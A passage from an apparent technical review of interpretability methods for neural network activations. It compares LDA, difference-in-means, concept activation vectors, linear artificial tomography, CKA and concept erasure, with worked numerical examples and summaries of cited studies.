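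Difference-in-means ignores how the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, takes this into account. It looks for the direction that maximises

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means after projection. The denominator is the variance that remains within the classes, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, averaged over the two classes. The solution is

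w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

In the example, Σ_W has 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere, Δμ is (4, 0), and the solution points along (10, −9), the same direction as the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression and LDA have the same direction in the limit of unlimited data, and no other score has a higher AUROC. Here LDA reaches 0.98, compared with 0.81 for difference-in-means.

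Another way to understand LDA is through whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction within the classes and no correlations. One way to whiten an activation is to multiply it by Σ_W^(−1/2). The difference between the class means then becomes Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, and projecting a whitened activation onto it gives

(Σ_W^(−1/2) h)·(Σ_W^(−1/2) Δμ) = h·(Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ)

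which is the LDA score. LDA is therefore difference-in-means in whitened coordinates. Whitening shrinks the directions in which activations vary for other reasons and stretches the quiet ones, where even a small shift between the classes is informative. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) notes that the whitening transformation is unique only up to rotation, but a rotation doesn't change inner products, so the score is the same. If the activations already vary equally in all directions within each class, whitening only rescales them, and LDA and difference-in-means coincide, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

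The drawback is that someone has to estimate Σ_W. With 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal:

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

In the example, this vector points along (10 + λ, −9). When λ = 0, it is the LDA direction. When λ = 10, the average variance per coordinate, it points along (20, −9) and the AUROC is 0.92. As λ grows, it approaches the difference-in-means direction. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the activations, which varies greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

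They then measured which directions in this family best detected truthfulness and sentiment, and which best steered the model, while holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was either at the difference-in-means end or closer to it than the best detection direction, as the distinction between filters and patterns would suggest. If the covariance of the activations is known, the LDA weights and Δμ contain the same information, because multiplying the weights by the covariance gives a multiple of Δμ. In the example, Σ_W times (10, −9) is (19, 0).

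### Concept activation vectors

Researchers working on images used linear classifiers to define concept directions before the term "representation engineering" was in use. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of a concept such as stripes and a set of random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell apart the network's activations on the two sets. They gave the name concept activation vector (CAV) to the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is the same as the w of a linear probe.

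Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept influences a network's own decisions, for example whether stripes make it more likely to recognise a zebra. For an input x with activation f(x), they calculated

S(x) = ∇g(f(x))·v

where g is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation, ∇g is its gradient, and v is the CAV at unit length. S(x) is positive if a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score. Their summary measure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which this is so.

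A random set of pictures also produces a CAV, so a single TCAV score can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and kept a result only if the average score differed significantly from 0.5. They also ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO". The top three all showed pinstripes, so the vector had captured something associated with the pictures of CEOs.

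The term has since taken on a broader meaning. *SwordBench* applies it to directions from several other methods, including difference-in-means, a median-based version of it that reduces the effect of outliers, and linear artificial tomography.

### Linear artificial tomography step by step

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT) as a baseline for reading concepts out of language models. Unlike an ordinary probe, LAT starts by prompting the model about the concept and, near the end, normally finds the concept's direction without labels. The full procedure has six steps.

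1. Put each text into a template that mentions the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For behaviours such as lying, which Zou and colleagues call functions, run the same text under two opposite instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be dishonest.
2. Record the activation at a chosen token. The default is the last one, where the model is about to say how much of the concept is present. The token that names the concept, such as "happiness", is an alternative. For functions, use each token of the response.
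3. Divide the activations into pairs, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and rescale every difference to length 1. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.
4. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. The first principal component is the reading vector, v.
5. Use labels to choose the sign, because PCA cannot distinguish v from −v.
6. Score a new input by its projection v·h, after applying the same template and the same normalisation as in training.

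Zou and colleagues describe this as unsupervised. Finding the direction requires no labels, but they used a few labelled examples to choose its sign and the best layer. In one test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they derived the direction from five examples generated by a language model and used five more for those two choices. With LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, picking the answer with the highest LAT score was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

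### Why the order of subtraction matters

PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean of its inputs. This is harmless for most data but can be disastrous for differences. Suppose that someone always subtracts the negative example from the positive one. Each difference is then

dᵢ = δ + eᵢ

where δ is the shift caused by the concept and eᵢ is everything else that differs within the pair, which averages out to zero. The mean of the differences is δ, so centring subtracts exactly the part that matters. PCA is left with the eᵢ and returns the main direction of unrelated variation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the extreme case in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging recovers the vector exactly, whereas PCA looks for the direction of highest variance, and after centring these differences have no variance at all.

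Reversing every other difference solves the problem. The mean is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing, and the covariance of the differences is approximately

δδᵀ + Cov(e)

The first principal component lies close to δ as long as the concept's contribution, ‖δ‖², is clearly larger than the variance of e in any direction.

Zou and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem. For functions, their formula multiplies the i-th difference by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses every other difference. For concepts, they pair texts at random without looking at the labels, so the order within each pair is unrelated to the concept. The reversal is necessary in practice, since an adaptation of their code by Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, subtracts the mean before running PCA. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies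 each difference by a randomly chosen +1 or −1, which has the same effect as reversing every other one.

*EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework, offers two versions of PCA. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving plus and minus half their difference. The mean is then always zero, so centring does not remove the concept. The other applies PCA to differences taken in a fixed order, so it reliably preserves the concept only if the PCA routine skips centring.

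bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, documents a case in which the problem occurred in repeng, a library for making steering vectors. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts replaced the topic with a list of ordinary words. The direction that the library returned had a cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, at every layer. It described how the ordinary words differed from each other and had almost nothing to do with oceans. Directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for difference-in-means. The finding applies only to sets with a constant positive prompt, but the faulty output was an ordinary-looking vector, so nobody would notice without such a check.

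LAT on random pairs finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the activations. The difference between two randomly chosen activations has twice the covariance of a single activation, so it has the same principal components. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, the method therefore amounts to PCA on the activations themselves. In the two-coordinate example, the largest source of variation is the shared fluctuation, so the first principal component points along (9, 7.2) and has an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for difference-in-means. If the two texts in each pair have the same sentence length, the fluctuation cancels, and PCA on the differences, with every other one reversed, recovers (1, 0).

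The template is therefore important because its question about the concept makes the concept account for more of the variation at the last token. Zou and colleagues found that leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy on a dataset about utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. Even with the template, a small fraction of their runs on question-answering benchmarks did much worse than average. They attribute this to small samples in which the first component captured some superficial feature of the texts.

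### Representation engineering is broader than LAT

Representation engineering covers both reading concepts and controlling them, and LAT is one method for reading. Zou and colleagues tested several techniques for control. Adding LAT reading vectors to the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B raised its TruthfulQA accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1%. Adding a contrast vector, which is the difference between the activations for the same input under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, raised it to 47.9%, but this takes more than three times as much computation when the model runs. A direction that reads a concept well may therefore be a weak way to control it.

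The name LAT is ambiguous. In the original paper, it covers the template, the choice of token and any linear model fitted to the result, including a logistic probe; PCA is only the usual choice. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, keeps this broad meaning. *L2V-CoT* (2025) describes LAT as ending in an average of directions, which is closer to difference-in-means. *AxBench* uses "LAT" for PCA on normalised differences between randomly paired token activations, with no template asking about the concept. Its LAT score is evidence only about that version, not about the procedure that Zou and colleagues recommend or representation engineering as a whole. Difference-in-means is also a standard reading method in representation engineering, as the survey by Wehner and colleagues shows, so a benchmark on which it beats LAT compares two representation engineering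 methods.

### The original comparison of directions

Zou and colleagues compared five ways of getting a direction for utility in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The data consist of pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. All five methods used the LAT template:

- Prompt difference subtracts the activation for the word "Hate" from the one for "Love" and needs no dataset.
- PCA takes the first principal component of unlabelled scenarios.
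- K-means divides unlabelled scenarios into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other.
- Mean difference subtracts the average for low-utility scenarios from the average for high-utility ones.
- Logistic regression uses the weights of a trained probe.

They tested whether each direction predicted which scenario was more pleasant, whether adding it to the activations made the model's continuations more positive, and whether projecting it out lowered accuracy. Logistic regression was the most accurate classifier, but adding or subtracting its direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Prompt difference did well at classification and steering, but removing its direction did not noticeably lower accuracy. PCA and K-means had substantial effects in all three tests, and mean difference did best overall.

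The paper presents these results as a chart. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, an earlier version of the experiment on the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat, gives approximate accuracies for classification:

| Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% |
| Difference between "Love" and "Hate" | 78% |
| Random direction | 60% |

Using thousands of labelled pairs thus raised the score by about five percentage points compared with using two words. The random directions scored above 50% partly because the experimenters turned every direction to point towards higher utility. At a middle layer, most of the directions had a high cosine similarity with one another, but the one from logistic regression was unlike all the others. It was also significantly worse than the others at steering in later layers.

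The earlier experiment used a stricter test of removal. After projecting out a direction, the experimenters trained a new classifier on separate data to see whether it could still recover the concept. Removing the logistic-regression direction made no visible difference. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, because it gives the two classes the same mean. In theory, this guarantees that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, apart from errors in estimating the means. PCA on paired differences also worked, but PCA and K-means on unpaired scenarios did poorly. They did better in the later experiment on the 13B model, possibly because the removal tests differed.

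Logistic regression may have relied on spurious correlations, as the experimenters suggest, but the two-coordinate example shows that there is another possible explanation. In that example, the fluctuation is uncorrelated with the concept, and the probe's weights are the best possible ones for detection. Projecting out (10, −9) reduces the distance between the class means only from 4 units to 2.7, so a new classifier could still recover part of the concept. Poor results at steering and removal therefore don't show that a probe has detected the wrong thing. The comparison also covers just one concept, and the experimenters measured steering with a classifier for sentiment, which is close to utility but not the same.

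### What each method needs

Every method requires a choice of layer and token. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Labels | Pairs | Training | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | For every training example | No | Iterative optimisation | Penalty strength, and the optimiser if there is no penalty |
| Difference-in-means | For every training example | No | None, only two averages | None |
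| LDA | For every training example | No | Covariance estimate and a matrix inversion | λ, if examples are few |
| CAV, as Kim and colleagues define it | Concept examples, with random ones as negatives | No | A linear classifier, typically retrained 500 times for the significance test | Classifier settings and the choice of random examples |
| LAT with PCA | A few, for the sign and the layer | Yes, random or matched | None, only PCA | Template, pairing, order of subtraction and number of pairs |

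## Why can the methods disagree about the same activations?

All the methods respond to the difference between positive and negative examples, but each compares it with something different. Kernel-target alignment compares it with the spread of the whole layer, cosine distance with the distance from the origin, and a probe with the variation within each class along the direction it reads. When a concept accounts for little of a layer's variance, the methods can give opposite answers even when applied correctly.

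### One layer, every method

Suppose that a layer has three independent coordinates and that half of the inputs are positive examples of a concept.

- Coordinate 1 contains the concept. It averages +1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class.
- Coordinate 2 is irrelevant. It averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 10.
- Coordinate 3 is always 50.

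The class means are 20 standard deviations apart on coordinate 1, so the concept could hardly be easier to read for someone who knew where to look. The methods nevertheless give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel-target alignment | 0.01 |
| Cosine distance between class means | 0.0008 |
| Logistic probe | Accuracy near 100% |
| Difference-in-means from 100 examples | AUROC around 0.56 |
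| LAT on unmatched pairs | AUROC around 0.5 |
| LAT on pairs matched on coordinate 2 | AUROC near 1 |

Kernel-target alignment is low because coordinate 2 has a variance of 100, which accounts for nearly all of the total covariance's Frobenius norm of √(1.01² + 100²), or about 100. The squared distance between the class means is 4, so the alignment is about 4/(4 × 100), or 0.01. With only 100 examples, shuffled labels would also score about 0.01 on average, so the true labels would be hard to tell from random ones.

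Cosine distance is low because coordinate 3 is large in both class means, (1, 0, 50) and (−1, 0, 50), which have a cosine of 2499/2501. Centring would not help, since it makes the distance 2 for any two balanced classes. Averaging over pairs that have the same value of coordinate 2 doesn't help much either. Those pairs have a distance of about 0.0008, while two random inputs from the same class have an average distance of about 0.037.

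Neither coordinate interferes much with the probe. Its constant term cancels the 50. Unless the penalty on its weights is very strong, training puts nearly all the weight on coordinate 1, where each class mean lies 10 standard deviations from the boundary.

With unlimited data, the difference-in-means would be (2, 0, 0) and would separate the classes perfectly. With 50 examples in each class, the difference between the two sample means on coordinate 2 has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50), which is 2, so a typical estimate is (2, 2, 0). Projecting onto this estimate is equivalent to adding coordinates 1 and 2, which puts the class means 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. The AUROC is Φ(0.2/√2), or 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It improves slowly with more data, and a typical error still leaves it at 0.67 with 1,000 examples in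 total and 0.92 with 10,000.

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, LAT returns the irrelevant coordinate on unmatched pairs and the concept's coordinate on matched ones. The match need not be exact, as long as the remaining difference on coordinate 2 is typically smaller than 2 units, the size of the shift the concept causes. Matched pairs would correct the difference-in-means in the same way.

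CKA weights directions by their variance, but a probe can use a direction with very little variance. In this example, the concept's coordinate, coordinate 1, has 1% of the layer's variance. Deleting it leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original layer and the edited copy, although a probe on the copy can do no better than guess. Deleting coordinate 2 instead lowers CKA to 0.01 and leaves the probe as accurate as before. Similarity scores can also depend on the coordinates' units. Dividing coordinates 1 and 2 by their standard deviations would raise the kernel-target alignment from 0.01 to 0.70 without making the concept any easier to separate.

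### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

CKA and linear readouts are more closely related than the example suggests. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that linear CKA measures how well the linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many decoding tasks.

They start with a single task. Let X be a centred representation of M inputs, and let z be a column with one target value per input, such as +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. They choose the readout weights w that maximise

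(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is large when the readout Xw agrees with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines what it penalises. The best weights are

w* = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz

If G is the covariance of the activations with a constant added to the diagonal, this is ridge regression, an ordinary linear fit with a penalty on large weights. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the weights are a multiple of Xᵀz. When the two classes are equally common and coded as +1 and −1, Xᵀz points in the direction of the difference between the class means.

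Harvey and colleagues then decode the same target from a second representation Y, with weights v*, and take the inner product of the two readouts, Xw* and Yv*, which they call the decoding similarity. They average it over random targets whose values have unit variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, then normalise the result so that a representation scores 1 with itself. This score equals linear CKA when G is a multiple of the identity, and a score from CCA, which ignores variance, when G is the covariance.

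Tossing a coin for every input generates one such target. For 1,000 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, almost all of them meaningless, and "true or false" is only one. A high CKA between two layers means that their readouts agree on average over all these tasks, but they may still disagree on a particular concept. The average also weights directions unequally, because each enters the normalisation with the square of its variance. In the three-coordinate layer, coordinate 2 contributes 10,000 and coordinate 1 about 1.

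Kernel-target alignment avoids the first problem but not the second. It uses the column of labels as its second representation, so a random target contributes only as far as it happens to correlate with the concept. But it still reads from the layer in the way CKA implies, which doesn't account for how much the activations vary within each class.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing readouts for one chosen target may be useful when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. They also show how to find the target on which two representations agree least. In the example, we can compare the original layer with the copy without coordinate 1, using the concept labels as the target. Apart from sampling error, the readout from the copy is zero, so the decoding similarity is zero too, even though CKA is 0.99995.

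Another option is to define similarity without geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if each contains exactly the same information about the input, however they arrange it. Multiplying coordinate 1 by 100 loses no information, so the original and rescaled layers are perfectly similar by this definition, even though their CKA is 0.02.

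Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found this kind of gap between CKA and probe results when comparing language models. They ran 16 models on 800 reasoning problems. In the layers before a model settled on its answer, the average CKA between models was 0.875. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome and 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

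The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the poor transfer may only show that the models use different coordinates, because rotating a model's activations changes the weights a probe needs but leaves CKA the same. Usama and Chang also used ordinary CKA, which is too high when there are few inputs. For unrelated random data with 800 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the approximation by Murphy and colleagues gives a CKA of 0.84. In Usama and Chang's own control, models with random weights had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). The high CKA is therefore poor evidence that the models had learned the same things, let alone that they represent correctness in the same way.

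### Removing components from a layer

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran the deletion experiment on a real network in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components from the activations of BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per layer, one after another, starting with those of least variance. At each stage they trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and measured the distance between the original and reduced representations.

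A distance means little without a reference point. Ding and colleagues counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. Besides CKA they tested the Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over, and a version of CCA called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). For the last layer, the changes became detectable at these points:

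| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% at the start, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA detected a change, the probe had lost more than half of that advantage.

As with the three-coordinate layer, the measures disagree because they weight directions differently. Suppose two representations have the same principal directions and differ only in their singular values, which measure how far the activations spread along each direction. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. CKA multiplies the two squared singular values for each direction, so a direction with ten times the spread in both representations counts 10,000 times as much. CCA ignores the singular values.

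This does not make CKA the worst measure in general. Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger distances go with larger differences in probe accuracy across many representations. In one test the representations came from ten models and all twelve layers. In the other, they came from ten models with different numbers of components deleted. The rank correlations were:

| What varied, besides the random seed | Probe task | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
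|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Sentiment of reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Layer | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Components deleted | Sentiment of reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

Of the similarity measures compared, CKA agreed most with the probe when the layer varied and least when the deleted components varied. This is plausibly because moving from one layer to another changes the high-variance directions along with everything else, so CKA can track the probe without measuring the concept. Agreement across layers therefore doesn't guarantee agreement after a small edit to one layer.

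### Erasing a concept

Deleting low-variance components removes many things at once. Concept erasure is a more direct test because it tries to remove one concept and leave the rest alone. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) applied several erasure methods to the same activations and measured the CKA between the original and edited versions.

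One of Pont and Garth's datasets was Waterbirds, which has pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase was the background. They took activations from ResNet-50, an image network, and reduced them to 128 dimensions. They then trained a linear probe to predict the background and measured leakage as the probe's balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Erasure reduced leakage from 80% to below 10%.

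CKA was still between 85.4% and 86.2% after four linear methods, INLP, LEACE, RLACE and LEOPARD. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, the concept was whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. Leakage fell from 42% to below 10%, but CKA was about 99% after the same four methods. Someone relying on CKA alone would conclude that the Jigsaw activations had barely changed.

These four methods stopped a linear probe from detecting the background but left most of the information in place, so CKA did not fail to register the loss of the concept. When Pont and Garth trained a small neural network as the probe instead, leakage on Waterbirds was still 71% to 75% after the methods, compared with 80% before.

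CKA also did not track accuracy on the main task. On Waterbirds, Pont and Garth found that accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 57% before erasure to between 14% and 28% after the four linear methods, even though CKA was high. On Jigsaw, CKA was only 17% after a non-linear method called Obliviator and about 99% after LEACE, yet worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 52.56% and 52.59%. Linear leakage was below 10% for both. Non-linear leakage did differ, at 21% for Obliviator and 36% for LEACE, but CKA cannot show whether a change in the activations concerns the concept, the task or neither.

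### Features with unequal variance

These results would matter less if networks gave the most variance to the concepts they rely on most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training networks to report several input features that were equally important to the task.

In the simplest experiment, the input was a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other bits was odd. A small network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, where both features have to be linearly readable, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

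For a concept with equally common classes, these shares translate directly into kernel-target alignment:

CKA(X, y) = (share of variance explained by the concept) × √γ

Here γ is the layer's effective dimensionality, which is the same for both features. The easy feature would therefore have a kernel-target alignment about ten times that of the hard feature, even though a linear probe could decode both perfectly.

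Methods based on principal components have the same problem. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four. LAT uses only the first component, so on unmatched inputs it would return something close to the easy feature even if the researcher was looking for the hard one.

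The network used the low-variance feature. Adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations with and without a feature flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its other answer. A smaller change was enough to flip the answer about the hard feature.

Easy features tend to occupy more variance than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several different ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare features also had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. However, one type of image network gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. The experiments show that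 variance can be a poor guide to importance, but they used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't establish how poor a guide it is in a large language model.

The bias toward easy features also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA that compares the distances between inputs in two networks. Two networks that had both learned hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Using cosine distance between the activations gave similar results. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

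Lampinen and colleagues argue that ignoring variance would create another large bias, because many directions contain only noise. In their simple network, all but two dimensions of the layer must be irrelevant to the output. Experiments on BERT support their argument. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models trained from different random seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem to the same degree. A probe avoids having to choose between these biases because it uses labels to find which low-variance directions matter, whereas a comparison between two layers uses no labels.

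### A non-linear alternative to CKA

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) criticize a different feature of linear CKA in *Beyond Linear Concepts*. They argue that it misses concepts that form curved or clustered shapes because it compares whole activation spaces through linear projections. Their method, concept-based alignment (CBA), uses clusters instead of directions and has three steps.

1. Rescale the activations of many tokens to length 1 and compress them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
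2. Find dense clusters in the compressed space and give each token a degree of membership in each cluster. Tokens in sparse regions may belong to none.
3. For every pair of tokens, calculate how similar their memberships are in each of the two layers, and compare the results.

If s(i, j) is the similarity of the memberships of tokens i and j in the first layer and t(i, j) is the same quantity in the second, the score is

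CBA = 1 − average over all pairs of |s(i, j) − t(i, j)|

The clusters in the two layers don't have to correspond to one another, just as CKA doesn't need matching columns.

Specht and colleagues compared CBA with two versions of CKA on nine language models by checking whether each layer's closest match was one of its direct neighbours. This was true for 97.8% of layers with linear CKA, 99.7% with CBA and 100% with RBF-kernel CKA. The best neighbour stood out from the other layers by an average of 2.5 standard deviations with CBA, 1.7 with RBF CKA and 1.3 with linear CKA. In Qwen3-8B, linear CKA showed two large blocks of similar layers and no visible detail between layers 6 and 36, whereas CBA showed finer structure there.

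This is good evidence that linear CKA can hide differences between layers, but weaker evidence that non-linearity is the reason. A baseline built from 512 ordinary principal components also revealed structure that linear CKA missed, and its best neighbours stood out by 1.9 standard deviations, more than with RBF CKA. Linear CKA's heavy weighting of a few high-variance directions could explain the difference without any curved concepts.

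CBA treats two tokens that belong to no cluster as perfectly alike, because their memberships are identical. In the median case only 45% of tokens fell into a cluster, so part of the score reflects agreement about which tokens to leave out. A score that varies more between layers also does not necessarily follow any particular concept better. Specht and colleagues did not compare CBA with probe accuracy, so it is unknown whether CBA would detect the loss of a concept when CKA does not.

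### What similarity measures can find and a probe cannot

A probe tests only for the concept that its labels define. Deleting coordinate 2 from the three-coordinate layer removes 99% of its variance and lowers CKA to 0.01, but a probe for the concept works as well as before. Someone who monitored the layer with that probe alone would miss the change. Ding and colleagues argue against replacing similarity measures with a handful of probes for this reason, since the probes may not capture all the ways in which two representations differ.

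Ding and colleagues also compared 100 versions of a BERT model that another group had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on trick pairs, in which the sentences share most of their words but one doesn't follow from the other. Ding and colleagues measured the distances between the models' activations on ordinary sentences only. These distances still correlated with the differences in accuracy on the trick pairs, at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. A researcher could have learned from them that the models differed in some important way, without ever having thought of the trick pairs.

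On some tests, the correlations were weak for every measure. When the models also differed in the seed used for their original training, CKA's correlation was 0.23 on a test with antonyms and 0.12 on one with numbers. For image networks tested on corrupted pictures, it was 0.04.

Methods without labels can also suggest which concepts to look for. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) followed the nearest neighbours of each picture through the layers of ResNet152, an image network, and looked for dense groups of activations. At layer 34 the pictures formed a single group. By around layer 97 they had split into two groups, animals and objects, and groups for the individual categories emerged around layer 140. Most of the change in which pictures were neighbours happened in a few layers near the output. Doimo could find the split without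 choosing "animal" as a concept in advance, but needed the picture categories to identify the two groups.

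## Which methods show where a concept is formed?

CKA, cosine distance, probes and concept directions can all show at which layers a concept is readable, but none of them shows on its own which part of the network computed it. To find that out, researchers must intervene by changing an activation during a run and measuring the effect. The parts that matter in these tests are often not the ones where the concept is easiest to read.

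### Three questions about location

People use "localisation" to mean finding the layer at which a concept can be read, the layer or component that computes it, or the direction or subspace of the activations that holds it.

The residual stream is the main reason why the layer that computes a concept can differ from the layer where it is easiest to read. If Δ(ℓ) is everything that layer ℓ adds to the stream, a fixed probe direction w gives this score after layer L:

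w·h(L) = w·h(0) + w·Δ(1) + … + w·Δ(L)

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, layer 9 moves positive examples 3 units further along w than negative ones, layer 10 adds 5 units to this gap, and no other layer changes it. The gap is then 0 through layer 8, 3 at layer 9, and 8 from layer 10 on. A probe at layer 30 therefore works about as well as one at layer 10, and small differences in noise determine which of the last 23 layers scores highest.

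Splitting the score this way shows which layers write the concept into the residual stream, but not always which layers compute it. For example, attention at layer 10 may only copy a result that an earlier layer computed at another token's position.

Researchers usually train a new probe at every layer, so they need to check the concept's direction separately from the probes' accuracy. High accuracy at layers 10 and 30 shows that the concept can be read at both, but the two probes may have very different weights.

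### Interventions as a check

The usual causal test is activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used on the statement about Chicago. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain it with antonyms. A clean prompt contains the pairs "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", so the right answer is "Dirty". A corrupted prompt, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", destroys the relation. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its average from clean runs. The component's causal effect is

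P("Dirty" | corrupted prompt with the replacement) − P("Dirty" | corrupted prompt)

averaged over many prompts.

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component or a direction and measures what gets worse. This tests whether the network needs what was removed, whereas patching tests whether a component is enough to restore an answer, so the two methods can give different results. For example, if two components perform the same function, removing either one alone may change nothing.

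Both tests also depend on which output the experimenter measures. A network may represent a concept that doesn't affect its next word, and a test that measures only the next word will miss it.

### CKA across vocabularies

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made CKA specific to a particular concept by using inputs that share an abstract rule but no vocabulary. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. At each layer, they calculated CKA between the final-token activations for sequences in one vocabulary and those for the matching sequences in the other.

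In Qwen3-8B, CKA was higher in the middle layers. The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the rule from each layer's update, Δ(ℓ), which avoids crediting a layer with information from earlier layers. They trained the classifiers on one vocabulary and tested them on the other. Accuracy rose at similar depths, while classifiers for the identity of a visible word did worse there.

These results make it more likely that the rule forms in the middle layers, but they don't prove it. Because CKA weights directions by variance, it can rise when differences between words shrink, even if the rule was just as readable before. A layer's update can also contain the rule because the layer amplified something already present.

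Zhang and colleagues therefore added interventions. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its original size. To test whether a later layer depends directly on an earlier one, they also subtracted the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input and recomputed only the later layer. In both cases the middle layers caused the largest changes.

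In another test, they ranked attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention layer, by how much information pairs of heads carried jointly that neither carried alone. Removing the top-ranked heads, which were concentrated in the middle layers, lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads.

The same broad pattern appeared in five models. But the interventions measured general disturbance and accuracy on reasoning problems, not whether the model lost the ABBA rule. They show that the middle layers matter for reasoning, but not that those layers compute the rule.

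### Attention heads chosen by similarity and by effect

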